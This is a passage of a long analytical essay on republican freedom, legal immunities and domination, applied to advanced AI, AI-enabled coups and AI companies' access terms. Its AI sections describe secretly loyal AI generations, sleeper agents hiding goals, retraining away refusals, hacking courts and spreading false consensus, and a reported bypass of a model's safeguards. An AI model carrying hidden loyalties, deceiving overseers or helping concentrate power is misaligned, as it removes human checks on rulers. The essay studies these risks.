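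Pettit applies the same idea to governments. A legislature can always change citizens' legal duties, so citizens have no general immunity against it. But in his view they can be free if they share equally in controlling it. His 2026 paper proposes a "tough-luck" test. People who learn that the state will build a prison near their homes should have good reason to think they were just unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on the authorities' hostility towards them.

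This makes republican freedom easier to achieve than an immunity against the state, but the comparison it relies on is questionable because the man with the drinks cabinet gave the instructions himself, while a citizen has one vote among millions. Carter has objected that a convicted prisoner does not want to be in prison, even if the voters control the police. If every reader of H's newspaper had an equal vote on whether to close it, H would be safer than under G alone but could still lose the vote.

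Davide Pala, a political philosopher at Manchester, asks whether having claims would end domination. Pala imagines three changes to a society of masters and slaves. In the first, the masters come to believe that God forbids them to interfere with the slaves. In the second, independent judges force the masters to leave the slaves alone. In the third, the slaves form a union strong enough to resist their masters. The slaves live much better in all three cases, but Pala thinks they remain dominated because they have no claims of their own. The pious masters owe their restraint to God rather than to the slaves, the judges could change their minds without owing the slaves an explanation, and the union protects its members only while enough of them stay in it.

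Pala concludes that claims are a necessary part of non-domination, just as duties to a friend are part of friendship, but argues that they are not sufficient. One reason is that we need the ideal of non-domination to decide which claims matter most and how to protect them. Another is that repeated interference with trivial choices can wear down a person's standing even if no single choice is important enough to protect.

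The case of the judges suggests that claims are insufficient for a more basic reason. If the judges can stop protecting the slaves, they may also be able to cancel any claims the slaves receive. Pala answers that a properly guaranteed right holds regardless of what other people come to prefer. But Pala also defines rights as claims in Hohfeld's strict sense, and such claims can be revocable. Most of the security in Pala's account comes from the guarantee, which would have to include something like an immunity.

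Riva (2024), in *Individual Freedom*, distinguishes six dimensions of freedom: non-subordination or immunity, permission, non-prevention, choice, non-subjection and self-determination. The first is formal, because the norms that put a slave under another person's authority make him unfree in this sense whether or not anyone uses that authority. Riva adds that everybody has this kind of freedom where there are no norms.

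Riva argues that it is a mistake to look for the one correct concept of freedom, because people have used the word for different things and have fought for all of them. On this view, H is free in that H has permission and faces no obstacles, but unfree in that H lacks an immunity. This seems a better answer than a simple yes or no, but it doesn't tell H how much to give up for an immunity, which a publisher bargaining with G would need to know.

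Newhouse, in *Kantian Equality as a Hohfeldian Immunity*, similarly reads Kant's innate right to freedom as a "molecule" of interdependent claims, liberties, powers and immunities. If freedom has this structure, a liberty without an immunity is only part of freedom.

### Three masters who could combine

An immunity always holds against somebody in particular, but republicans want people to be free of everyone's unchecked power. Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with the slave together, though none could do so alone. One master is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse. Simpson says each of the kind masters plainly dominates the slave, because the slave would suffer if either changed her mind.

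If all three masters are kind, two would have to change their minds before anyone could interfere, but Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated. The slave would be wise to stay on good terms with them, which is the kind of dependence Pettit says a free person should not have. Nothing outside the masters' wills prevents them from combining against him, and Pettit insists that goodwill alone never makes anybody free.

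Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a village well. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in the village has come to reject caste completely, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. The villagers could still attack him together if they changed their minds. Simpson argues that the man is therefore still unfree by Pettit's standard, and so is anyone whose neighbors could gang up on them, including kings and generals.

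Simpson argues that Pettit can't reply that only a single person or an organised body can dominate, and that people who merely might combine are neither, because Pettit's own theory depends on the ability of ordinary people to combine. Citizens keep their government in check by being ready to protest and, if necessary, to revolt, and nobody can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares them with holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to save a swimmer. They have the ability to save him before they link arms, although none of them has it individually. Either citizens have this kind of ability against the state, in which case they also have it against any one of their neighbours, or they lack it and the state dominates them all.

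Frank Lovett and Pettit replied in 2019, and Pettit restates the reply in his 2026 paper. He distinguishes an existing agent's ability to interfere from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist, and he counts only the first as domination. A group of strangers who could overpower H if they organised, but who have no plan to do so, is not yet an agent that can interfere with H.

Pettit now allows that a loosely organised group can dominate if its members have a plan that each expects the others to follow. In his example, the customers in a café full of hostile racists dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back them up in telling that person to leave. But citizens control a government through elections, courts and protests, which give them no plan for attacking an individual. Pettit borrows Lovett's comparison with drivers, who use the rules of the road to avoid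 collisions together but have no such plan for running down cyclists.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that citizens wouldn't need such a plan, because they could stop restraining the state and let it do the harm. Pettit answers that stopping together also takes coordination. He finds the same mistake in the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that if people keep a tyrant in power by obeying him, they must be able to bring him down by no longer obeying. Each person may be willing to stop and still have no reason to expect that the others will.

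The reply works better for a large population than for three masters in one house, because millions of citizens would find it hard to agree to persecute H, while three masters could agree easily. If the slave becomes dominated only when they agree, his freedom until then has depended on their not agreeing. In a 2019 response, which Moen summarises, Simpson made the related point that the social norms that keep people from combining can change, so everybody still depends on other people's wills. Simpson draws the older republican conclusion that no institution can make people free unless their fellow citizens also have some civic virtue.

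Moen uses two measures to explain why any account of freedom runs into this kind of trouble. An account's *scope* is the range of interference that it counts as making people unfree. Its *robustness* is how far it requires people to be safe from interference even if others' attitudes towards them changed. Pure negative freedom has the greatest possible scope, because any prevention by other people counts as making a person unfree. It has the least robustness, because a person is unfree to do something only if someone would in fact prevent it.

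The more robustly an account of freedom requires people to be protected from interference, the less interference it can count as a loss of freedom, because protection itself involves interference. Guards who protect H's printing works from R, for example, interfere with R by preventing a break-in. Pettit handles this by excluding interference that people control, and by accepting protection that punishes offenders instead of stopping every offence. The political theorists Christian List and Laura Valentini tried to avoid the trade-off with "freedom as independence", which counts all interference as a loss of freedom and also demands protection against it. Moen argues that this makes freedom impossible, because the protection would itself make people unfree.

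Complete robustness is impossible on any account, since people can always interfere if enough of them want to. Moen thinks republican freedom may still be possible because Pettit asks only for enough protection that people have no good reason to be anxious. But Pettit doesn't say exactly how much that is, so Moen leaves the question open.

Simpson's objection is much less damaging to H's narrower aim. H can't be safe from every possible combination of people, but that is no reason to leave G with a power G could use alone and at any time. Removing that power would make H dependent on many people's decisions instead of one person's, which would usually be a large improvement even if it fell short of republican freedom.

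### Inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. He thinks people object to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be another's inferior because the other has power over them, has more power over third parties, or enjoys more respect for no good reason. Some of these inequalities are harmless because, for example, they are brief, easy to escape, or arise between people who are otherwise equals.

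Kolodny also thinks that only natural persons can be someone's superior, and that it makes no sense to rank a person below a company or a state. He thinks a citizen's complaint is against the officials, because the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. Officials avoid being superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, have to answer to citizens, and meet a few similar conditions.

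On Kolodny's account, H's problem would be having to live as G's social inferior, and the revocability of the permission would matter only as a sign of that relationship. If the permission came from an official whom H could help to vote out, and who could revoke it only for reasons that applied equally to everyone, H might have no serious complaint despite lacking an immunity. This fits the way most people regard a driving licence, since few drivers feel enslaved by the authorities' power to take it away.

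Pettit answers that words like "master" and "servitude" have always referred to power over someone, and that low rank is mostly a consequence of that power. He adds that a person can be dominated without knowing it, as H would be if G had hidden the power to revoke H's liberty. As he reads Kolodny, subordination has to register with the people involved. Greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. On that view, the stronger party could end the subordination by disowning the power, and the weaker party could end it by becoming defiant.

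Pettit thinks this asks too little of the law. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, nineteenth-century law gives Torvald authority over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination were the only problem, it would be solved if Torvald regretted his authority and never used it, even if the law stayed the same. Pettit thinks Nora would still need the law to change. He compares laws against domination to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease just by being in the blood, even if the person doesn't know about them.

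The Torvald example is persuasive, although Kolodny could say that a law giving husbands authority ranks women below men whatever one husband feels. The comparison with antibodies is weaker, because antibodies work on their own while a law needs people to apply it. It does show that someone can have or lack protection without noticing, as Hohfeld's landowner lacked it once the sheriff received the writ.

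*What Is the Point of Nondomination?* (Cass 2023) takes a position between the two. It keeps the republican claims that goodwill isn't enough and that people need suitable laws, but argues that the point of protecting people from domination is to give them equal civic status, not freedom. This avoids the objection that republican freedom is impossible. It also describes H's loss under a permanently kind G rather well, since H has the same liberties as a publisher with an immunity but lacks that publisher's standing to deny G's authority over the newspaper.

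### A friendly superintelligence

An AI system far more capable than any human being could resemble the kind master. Researchers who worry that such a superintelligence might harm people have often focused on making it friendly, so that it would look after human interests. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that success would still be a disaster. He starts from a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people are lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. A pet remains under its owner's control even if the owner is kind. Drawing on Pettit's work, Sparrow reasons that a superintelligence would dominate people if it could interfere with their choices without having to consult their interests, however well it treated them. He concludes that anyone who believes AI research could produce such a system should reconsider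 whether to do the research at all.

Kolodny's theory doesn't obviously support this conclusion. A machine isn't a natural person, so people couldn't be its social inferiors, just as they couldn't be a company's. Sparrow's argument depends on the republican claim that unchecked power is objectionable whoever or whatever has it.

Morgan Luck replied in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. An all-powerful God could likewise interfere with anyone at any time, so everyone would be dominated in Pettit's sense, yet many believers are glad to think that such a God exists. If they are not confused, a dominated person can still have a very good life.

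Luck and Sparrow can agree that people would lose some freedom and still disagree about how much that matters. The loss might seem small to someone whose child a superintelligence had cured of cancer. Sparrow's reference to slavery makes the loss sound greater, but slaves suffered much besides domination, including violence and forced labour, which a friendly system would not inflict.

The comparison with God is reassuring only if the machine's kindness is equally reliable. Believers usually hold that God is good by nature and could not become cruel. Pettit accepts that an internal limit can prevent domination if it makes a person unable to interfere, as a phobia might, but not if the person merely prefers not to interfere. A superintelligence that could not turn against people might pass this test. If developers had trained a superintelligence to be kind but could later train it differently,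 people would depend on those developers.

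## What does a legal immunity rest on, and how could AI remove it?

Suppose H gains an immunity. The territory's charter now provides that G has no power to revoke H's permission to publish, and an independent court applies the charter. If G orders the newspaper closed anyway, the order is void, but a police officer can still carry it out by breaking the presses. Whether H prints tomorrow's issue depends on what a number of other people do, and advanced AI could let G enforce the order without most of them.

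### How people stop a void order

H's lawyer takes the order to court, and the judge declares it void. Other officials then have to accept the ruling. The chief of police tells the officers to stay in the station, and the clerk leaves H's name on the register of licences. Finally, the people G asks to carry out the order have to refuse. If a few officers set off for the printing works anyway, their colleagues have to stop them.

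This can go wrong at any point. If the judge sides with G, the officials have no ruling in H's favor to follow. If the judge sides with H but the police treat G's word as final, H still has no newspaper, and a second ruling can't fix that.

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart explained why officials listen to judges. He argued that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", which officials use to identify valid law. The rule may refer them to an authoritative text, such as the charter, or to whatever a parliament enacts. It exists because officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't, not because a higher law makes it valid. Ordinary citizens need only obey the law most of the time, for any reason, but officials must treat the rule as a shared standard for their work. Hart meant this account to replace an older picture of law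 as a sovereign's coercive orders. He argued in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that the older picture could not reproduce important features of a modern legal system.

On Hart's account, H can lose protection in two ways. If some officers break the presses while other officials go on applying the charter, H still has an immunity and the officers have broken the law. But if officials in general start treating G's decrees as final, the law has changed and H no longer has an immunity, even though nobody has changed the charter's text.

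### Why rulers need help

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, La Boétie argued that tyrants depend on their subjects' obedience, which he explained by a chain of helpers. Five or six people influence the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and they maintain six thousand more, who govern provinces, manage money and carry out orders. Further along the chain, millions of people have something to gain. La Boétie had little faith in bodyguards, and remarked that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by their guards.

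David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century. He reasoned that the governed always have more physical force than their governors, so every government rests on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his guards. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz attributes the same theory of law and coercion to Hume and Hart. Both explain a government's authority partly by what the people who serve it accept.

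This dependence doesn't protect H by itself. La Boétie's six thousand carry out the tyrant's orders, often eagerly, and the reluctant ones face the difficulty Pettit raised of all stopping together. But G can't padlock the printing works, guard the gate, arrest the printers and collect the taxes alone, so G has to worry that helpers will refuse.

### Three ways to do without the helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same observation and argues that advanced AI could end the dependence. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Of the more than two hundred coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some needed only a few battalions because these kept other forces from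 intervening. Mature democracies have mostly avoided coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

The first risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not trained on which comes first. If G's police robots have the same training, they may padlock the works even after the judge declares the closure void, if G insists that it is lawful. The judge has no further power to stop them, and no human officer is left who might refuse. G could also break strikes by replacing the strikers with AI. After a coup, a ruler could even replace the supporters who made it possible, so La Boétie's five or six favourites would be replaced as well as the six thousand.

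G might not need an unlawful order, because an immunity against revocation doesn't cover G's other legal powers. Governments often have powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. G could inspect the printing works every morning, audit every invoice and prosecute H's reporters for every parking offence.

Secret loyalty, the second risk factor, could defeat H even if G respected the charter. Forethought worries most about the head of a leading AI company. Once AI systems do the company's research, this person could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until governments and armies were using it. The robots in H's territory might come from such a company and have passed every test. If H then printed something that annoyed the company's head, the robots could shut down H's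 printing.

H has a legal immunity against the company's head, just as H has one against R, the rival publisher. But the immunity against the company's head has no effect, because the head controls the robots and neither G nor the court has anyone else to send to enforce it.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that this kind of deception was still basic, easy to discover and laborious to create. It expected methods of hiding and detecting loyalties to improve together. The danger would be greatest if auditors had much weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

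The third risk factor, exclusive access to the most capable AI, doesn't require robots in the police. Forethought estimated that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain. G could use these copies to find loopholes in the charter or hack the equipment of any force that might defend the court.

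G could also use AI to change what officials believe about each other. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone that the coup already has broad support. Similarly, on the night of the court's ruling, every officer in H's territory might receive a message that all the others have accepted G's order. Officers who would have refused if they expected others to refuse might then give in. This would undermine the official acceptance that Hart described, because officials follow a shared standard partly because they believe their colleagues do too. Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, argues that people should expect control of information to matter again because it mattered so much in past coups.

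If G used software to replace every official except the judge, it would be unclear whether H still had a legal immunity, because Hart had human officials in mind. If software that applies whatever G tells it counts as an official, the rule of recognition in use is that G's word is law, and H has lost the immunity. If only people can accept a rule, the one remaining judge is hardly enough to sustain a legal system.

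### Rival developers, open models and refusals

G may not be the only one with good AI. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country. But it expected the number of leading developers to fall as training costs rose, as AI sped up research for whoever was ahead, and as governments considered merging projects for security. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. The same three companies still lead in late 2026, so there is not yet a single leading developer. But competition between them helps H only if a rival can act inside the territory. If all the police robots run on one company's system, the other two companies can't intervene.

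Foreign states are another possible check. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in March 2026, Hadshar agreed that rivals helped to end earlier tyrannies. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. But this check would disappear if one state dominated the world. Rival states might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them, though Hadshar isn't sure this will be technically possible.

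A November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, considers one way a state could get so far ahead. The United States could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying, and might use it to shut rivals out of space. They could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. Even if they succeeded, H might wait a long time for help. In Hong Kong, for example, *Apple Daily* closed despite Britain's objections.

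H and the judge could also get capable AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are only some months behind the leading models. Forethought replies that a lag of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI is accelerating AI research, and that developers are unlikely to publish the most dangerous capabilities.

An identical model would not necessarily put H on equal terms with G either. James Tillman, writing in *ForeWord* in November 2026, describes models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even far more than they used on each task in training. If 99% of a model's training compute went on tasks that used at most N operations each, the model might still do better with 1,000N. Tillman thinks that AI developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. If they succeed more widely,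 G could get much more than H out of the same model by owning more chips. Safety testers would also find it harder to rule out a dangerous ability, because it might appear only when someone used far more compute than the testers did.

AI systems might instead refuse, as a conscientious officer would. Forethought doesn't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But leaders will have reasons to demand obedience, especially in a crisis. In 2025, employees of AI companies had access to "helpful-only" models with few safeguards, and further training can remove a model's refusals. If G controls that training, a robot's refusal to close H's newspaper is no more secure than the permission H started with.

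Even a refusal that nobody could remove would have to follow some standard. Forethought points out that robots that always obey the court, which H would probably like, could let the court itself stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the right to make and carry out laws as well, a human army would be unlikely to support it, but robots that always obeyed it would. One alternative is to have AI predict what the judges would decide if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though Forethought admits that this is less well defined. Human officials make this kind of judgement without written instructions, but it is difficult to specify for a machine in advance.

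G's machines also need electricity, chips and repairs. As long as people run the power station, they can cut off G's electricity, so replacing the police would still leave G dependent on engineers. Forethought answers that robots could eventually do physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But it accepts that robots must improve greatly before they can match people at every task. Hadshar told Qureshi that shortages of computing power might slow the growth of an AI workforce, but that such a workforce would still grow much faster than a human one.

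This seems the best of the objections for the next few years, because people still do nearly all of this work. But a strike could come too late, since robots could close a newspaper in a morning while power workers might need days to agree to strike. G could also send the same robots to the power station.

### Claude Mythos and gradual change

In April 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, published the following month, revisited Forethought's argument and concluded that Mythos made some coups more plausible, mainly because fewer people would have to take part.

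The post describes a coup in six steps:

1. A small group gets early or privileged access to AI that is very good at hacking.
2. It finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times an attack for a crisis, such as a disputed election or succession.
4. The attack weakens public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate.
5. The group uses its existing contacts in politics, the civil service or the security forces to claim authority.
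6. Defenders struggle because some of them have much less capability and information than others.

The author thinks Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. The fifth still needs human allies. In H's territory, plotters with such a model might shut down the court's computers and the police radio on the night of the ruling, so that few officers heard about the ruling. They would still need officers of their own to seize the printing works. Mythos is therefore evidence for Forethought's argument about exclusive access, but weaker evidence about whether a ruler could govern without human helpers.

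The post's author also worried about who decides which people get access. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The author called this a useful precedent and thought Anthropic was behaving responsibly, but objected that one private company was choosing whom to protect and whom to trust, with no agreed rules.

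Some readers disagreed with the emphasis. One argued that the longer Anthropic kept Mythos to itself, the stronger the incentive for others to pressure or infiltrate the company. Another argument was that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, so a new software flaw rarely decides the outcome. A reader suggested that the first AI-enabled takeovers might happen in "rogue countries". The author agreed, and thought those most at risk might be weak states that rely on a few digital systems and have poor civilian control of the army. By the end of 2026, rival developers had matched Mythos's hacking ability, as the author had predicted. This made the capability less exclusive, but also gave it to more people who might misuse it.

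Hadshar has put more weight on gradual change, though she still finds deliberate attempts to seize power more worrying. When Qureshi asked about checks and balances, she said they had evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and might not work at the speed of AI. In her example, Americans still vote, but political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best state benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

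In a territory like that, G might have no reason to close H's newspaper. H would keep the liberty, the claims and the immunity, and could still print the truth about G, but readers would have lost most of their means of acting on it.

### Overseers who cannot keep up

A court can strike down a revocation only if it recognises it as a revocation. G's AI systems might draft four thousand pages of rules on paper, ink, road tolls and insurance that each seem harmless but together make it impossible for H to buy newsprint. The judge would have to notice their combined effect before declaring any of them void.

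Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in mental ability between rulers and the people they govern. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons a government gives them. A legislature that delegates authority to a central bank must be able to judge the bank's performance and take the authority back. On Pettit's account of freedom, people must also be able to tell when interference is arbitrary.

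Rost applies six tests to an imaginary superintelligence with limited authority to govern: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, non-domination, whether it stays within its remit, and resilience. It fails four. Better institutions might solve two of the problems, keeping it within its remit and making the arrangement resilient. Rost thinks the other two, giving citizens reasons they can understand and preventing domination by something permanently more capable than they are, call for new political theory.

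Rost also finds that normally independent checks begin to fail together because they all rely on the same ability to understand what the system is doing. Suppose a judge, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss one disguised revocation in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The chance rises to one in ten if they all miss it for the same reason, because nobody without G's AI could have spotted it.

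Rost's argument is about an AI that governs, and applies less directly to a human ruler who uses one. G is no cleverer than the judge, and a judge with an equally capable AI system could search the four thousand pages as fast as G produced them. The problem returns if the judge's system is much weaker than G's or secretly loyal to G.

Overseers can also judge some things by results. Rost discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. To judge this, people need to assess the authority's record but not understand its reasoning. Anyone in the territory could see that H's newspaper had stopped appearing, although the judge might need a very capable AI system to establish that G's rules were the cause.

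## What do AI companies' grants and commitments give other people today?

The judge in H's territory would probably get a capable AI system the way most people do, by accepting a company's terms of service. The company keeps the model on its own servers, and customers use it over the internet. This "hosted" access is a permission much like the one G gave H, and the company can usually withdraw it. Someone who wants more security can download a less capable model or trust AI companies' promises about their own conduct.

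### Permission to use a hosted model

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, "Anthropic gives Customer permission to use the Services". Like the owners of the shrimp salad in Hohfeld's example, Anthropic controls the thing it permits others to use. The permission is useless unless Anthropic's servers respond, so a customer needs a claim that Anthropic keep delivering the service as well as a liberty to use it.

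The table compares these terms with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's consumer *Terms of Use* (2026), and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, still refer to that agreement and override it where the two conflict.

| Agreement | Can the company end access simply because it wants to? | Other grounds for cutting access off | Usual limit on damages |
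|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Yes, on 30 days' notice | A security risk, suspected misuse, a legal ban, a material rise in costs, or the loss of a supplier | A year's fees, and nothing for a suspension |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, with a refund for the unused part of a subscription bought on its website | A breach or a legal requirement | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
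| OpenAI, consumer | Only by discontinuing a service, with notice and a refund | A breach, a legal requirement, or use that could cause harm | A year's payments or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, business | No, not before the agreed term ends | A legal requirement, a breach, or a security emergency | A year's payments, unless the misconduct was wilful |

Anthropic has expressly kept the power to revoke its customers' permission to use its services. Albert Cowell could at least complain that the racecourse had broken its promise, but a subscriber to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has no such promise. Anthropic may suspend or discontinue a consumer's access "at any time without notice", though it undertakes to try to give reasonable warning if it stops offering a service. A business customer's 30 days' notice is more useful because it allows time to move to another supplier. Anthropic may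 also rewrite the terms to remove this protection, but only with 30 days' notice of the change.

OpenAI gives its business customers something closer to a promise not to revoke. It "will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", and neither side may end the agreement early except for a few reasons, such as insolvency or a serious breach that the other side fails to correct. If OpenAI cut off a customer mid-term because someone else offered more for the same servers, the customer would arguably still have permission to use the model, since the agreement doesn't let OpenAI end it for that reason. But the model would not respond, and the customer would have to seek damages or an order restoring the service.

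Under Anthropic's consumer terms, subscribers agree that money would not be an adequate remedy if they misused the service, and that they will not oppose an injunction. The terms contain no matching provision for subscribers who lose access.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

All these agreements let the company cut off access when the law requires it. A customer's liberty to use the model therefore depends on the company's liberty to offer it, which a government may be able to take away.

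On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

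Commerce had used a power over Anthropic, replacing its liberty to serve foreign customers with a duty not to serve them without a licence. Anthropic then used its own powers over its customers. It could cite the order to justify cutting off foreign customers, but the order did not forbid it to serve Americans. Even so, it hardly needed a reason to suspend Americans under its consumer terms. Its business terms probably allowed it to suspend them too, because they permit suspension if Anthropic reasonably believes that serving a customer is illegal, or if keeping the service legal would materially raise its costs.

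A promise by Anthropic never to withdraw Fable 5 would not have saved anyone's access, because the Commerce Department would not have been a party to it. Even an immunity against Anthropic would not have protected users against the government.

It is less clear that Commerce had the power it used. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

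Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. US rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers, and never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A Commerce Department bureau explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology isn't one either.

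Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with software sold in machine-readable form. An engineer can sometimes recover the source code from such software, yet the rules don't count giving the software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems a good answer to the argument that access is already a release, although distillation may be a good reason for Congress to change the rules.

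If *Harvard Law Review* is right, Commerce had no power to restrict foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic had an immunity against that part of the order. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed all of it. A company that ignores an export order risks a court later upholding it.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5, tried to get a court to decide by suing the government on 23 June. Its complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That licence was a weak basis for a complaint against Anthropic, which had reserved so many powers to suspend it. Legion's argument against the government, that Commerce had exceeded its authority, was better. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek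 an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

No judge ruled on Legion's case. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The National Front had several months to enforce its booking in Great Yarmouth, but Legion lost its access for about as long as it might take to get a first hearing, so an independent court was little help.

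Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models and found they could do the same. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

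Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. On Pettit's account, a power that one department can use without having to persuade anyone else looks fairly close to arbitrary, even if the department uses it for good reasons.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in a statute and based on technical facts. It was not asking for an immunity, because it would still have a liability, though one that it and its customers could predict.

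The settlement gave customers back the liberty they had held on 11 June, with the same liability to lose it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the parties negotiated through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government.

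The government's power also affected OpenAI, which had not publicly received such a letter. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that this should not become the long-term default.

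An executive order from earlier that month describes the government's review of new models as voluntary. An article in Just Security argues that the review had to be voluntary because the president could not create a compulsory licensing system without authority from Congress. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. If the president has no power to require a licence, developers have an immunity in law, but it is worth little to them while they expect a refusal to result in an export order.

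### A copy of the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without using the developer's servers. A licence sets out what people may do with these "open-weight" models, and licences differ in how far they let the developer later change or withdraw that permission.

Many AI developers use the Apache License 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for ordinary software in 2004. Under it, each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence. "Irrevocable" could mean that the contributor surrenders the power to revoke or only promises not to use it, the two readings that Hohfeld and Langdell argued over. Next to "perpetual", the first reading is more natural. The licence still has conditions. Anyone who sues alleging that the software infringes a patent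 loses the separate patent licence that Apache 2.0 also grants.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is more restrictive. It grants a "non-exclusive, worldwide, non-transferable and royalty-free limited license", without the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable". Meta may terminate the agreement if the user breaches any of its terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, which Meta is free to refuse.

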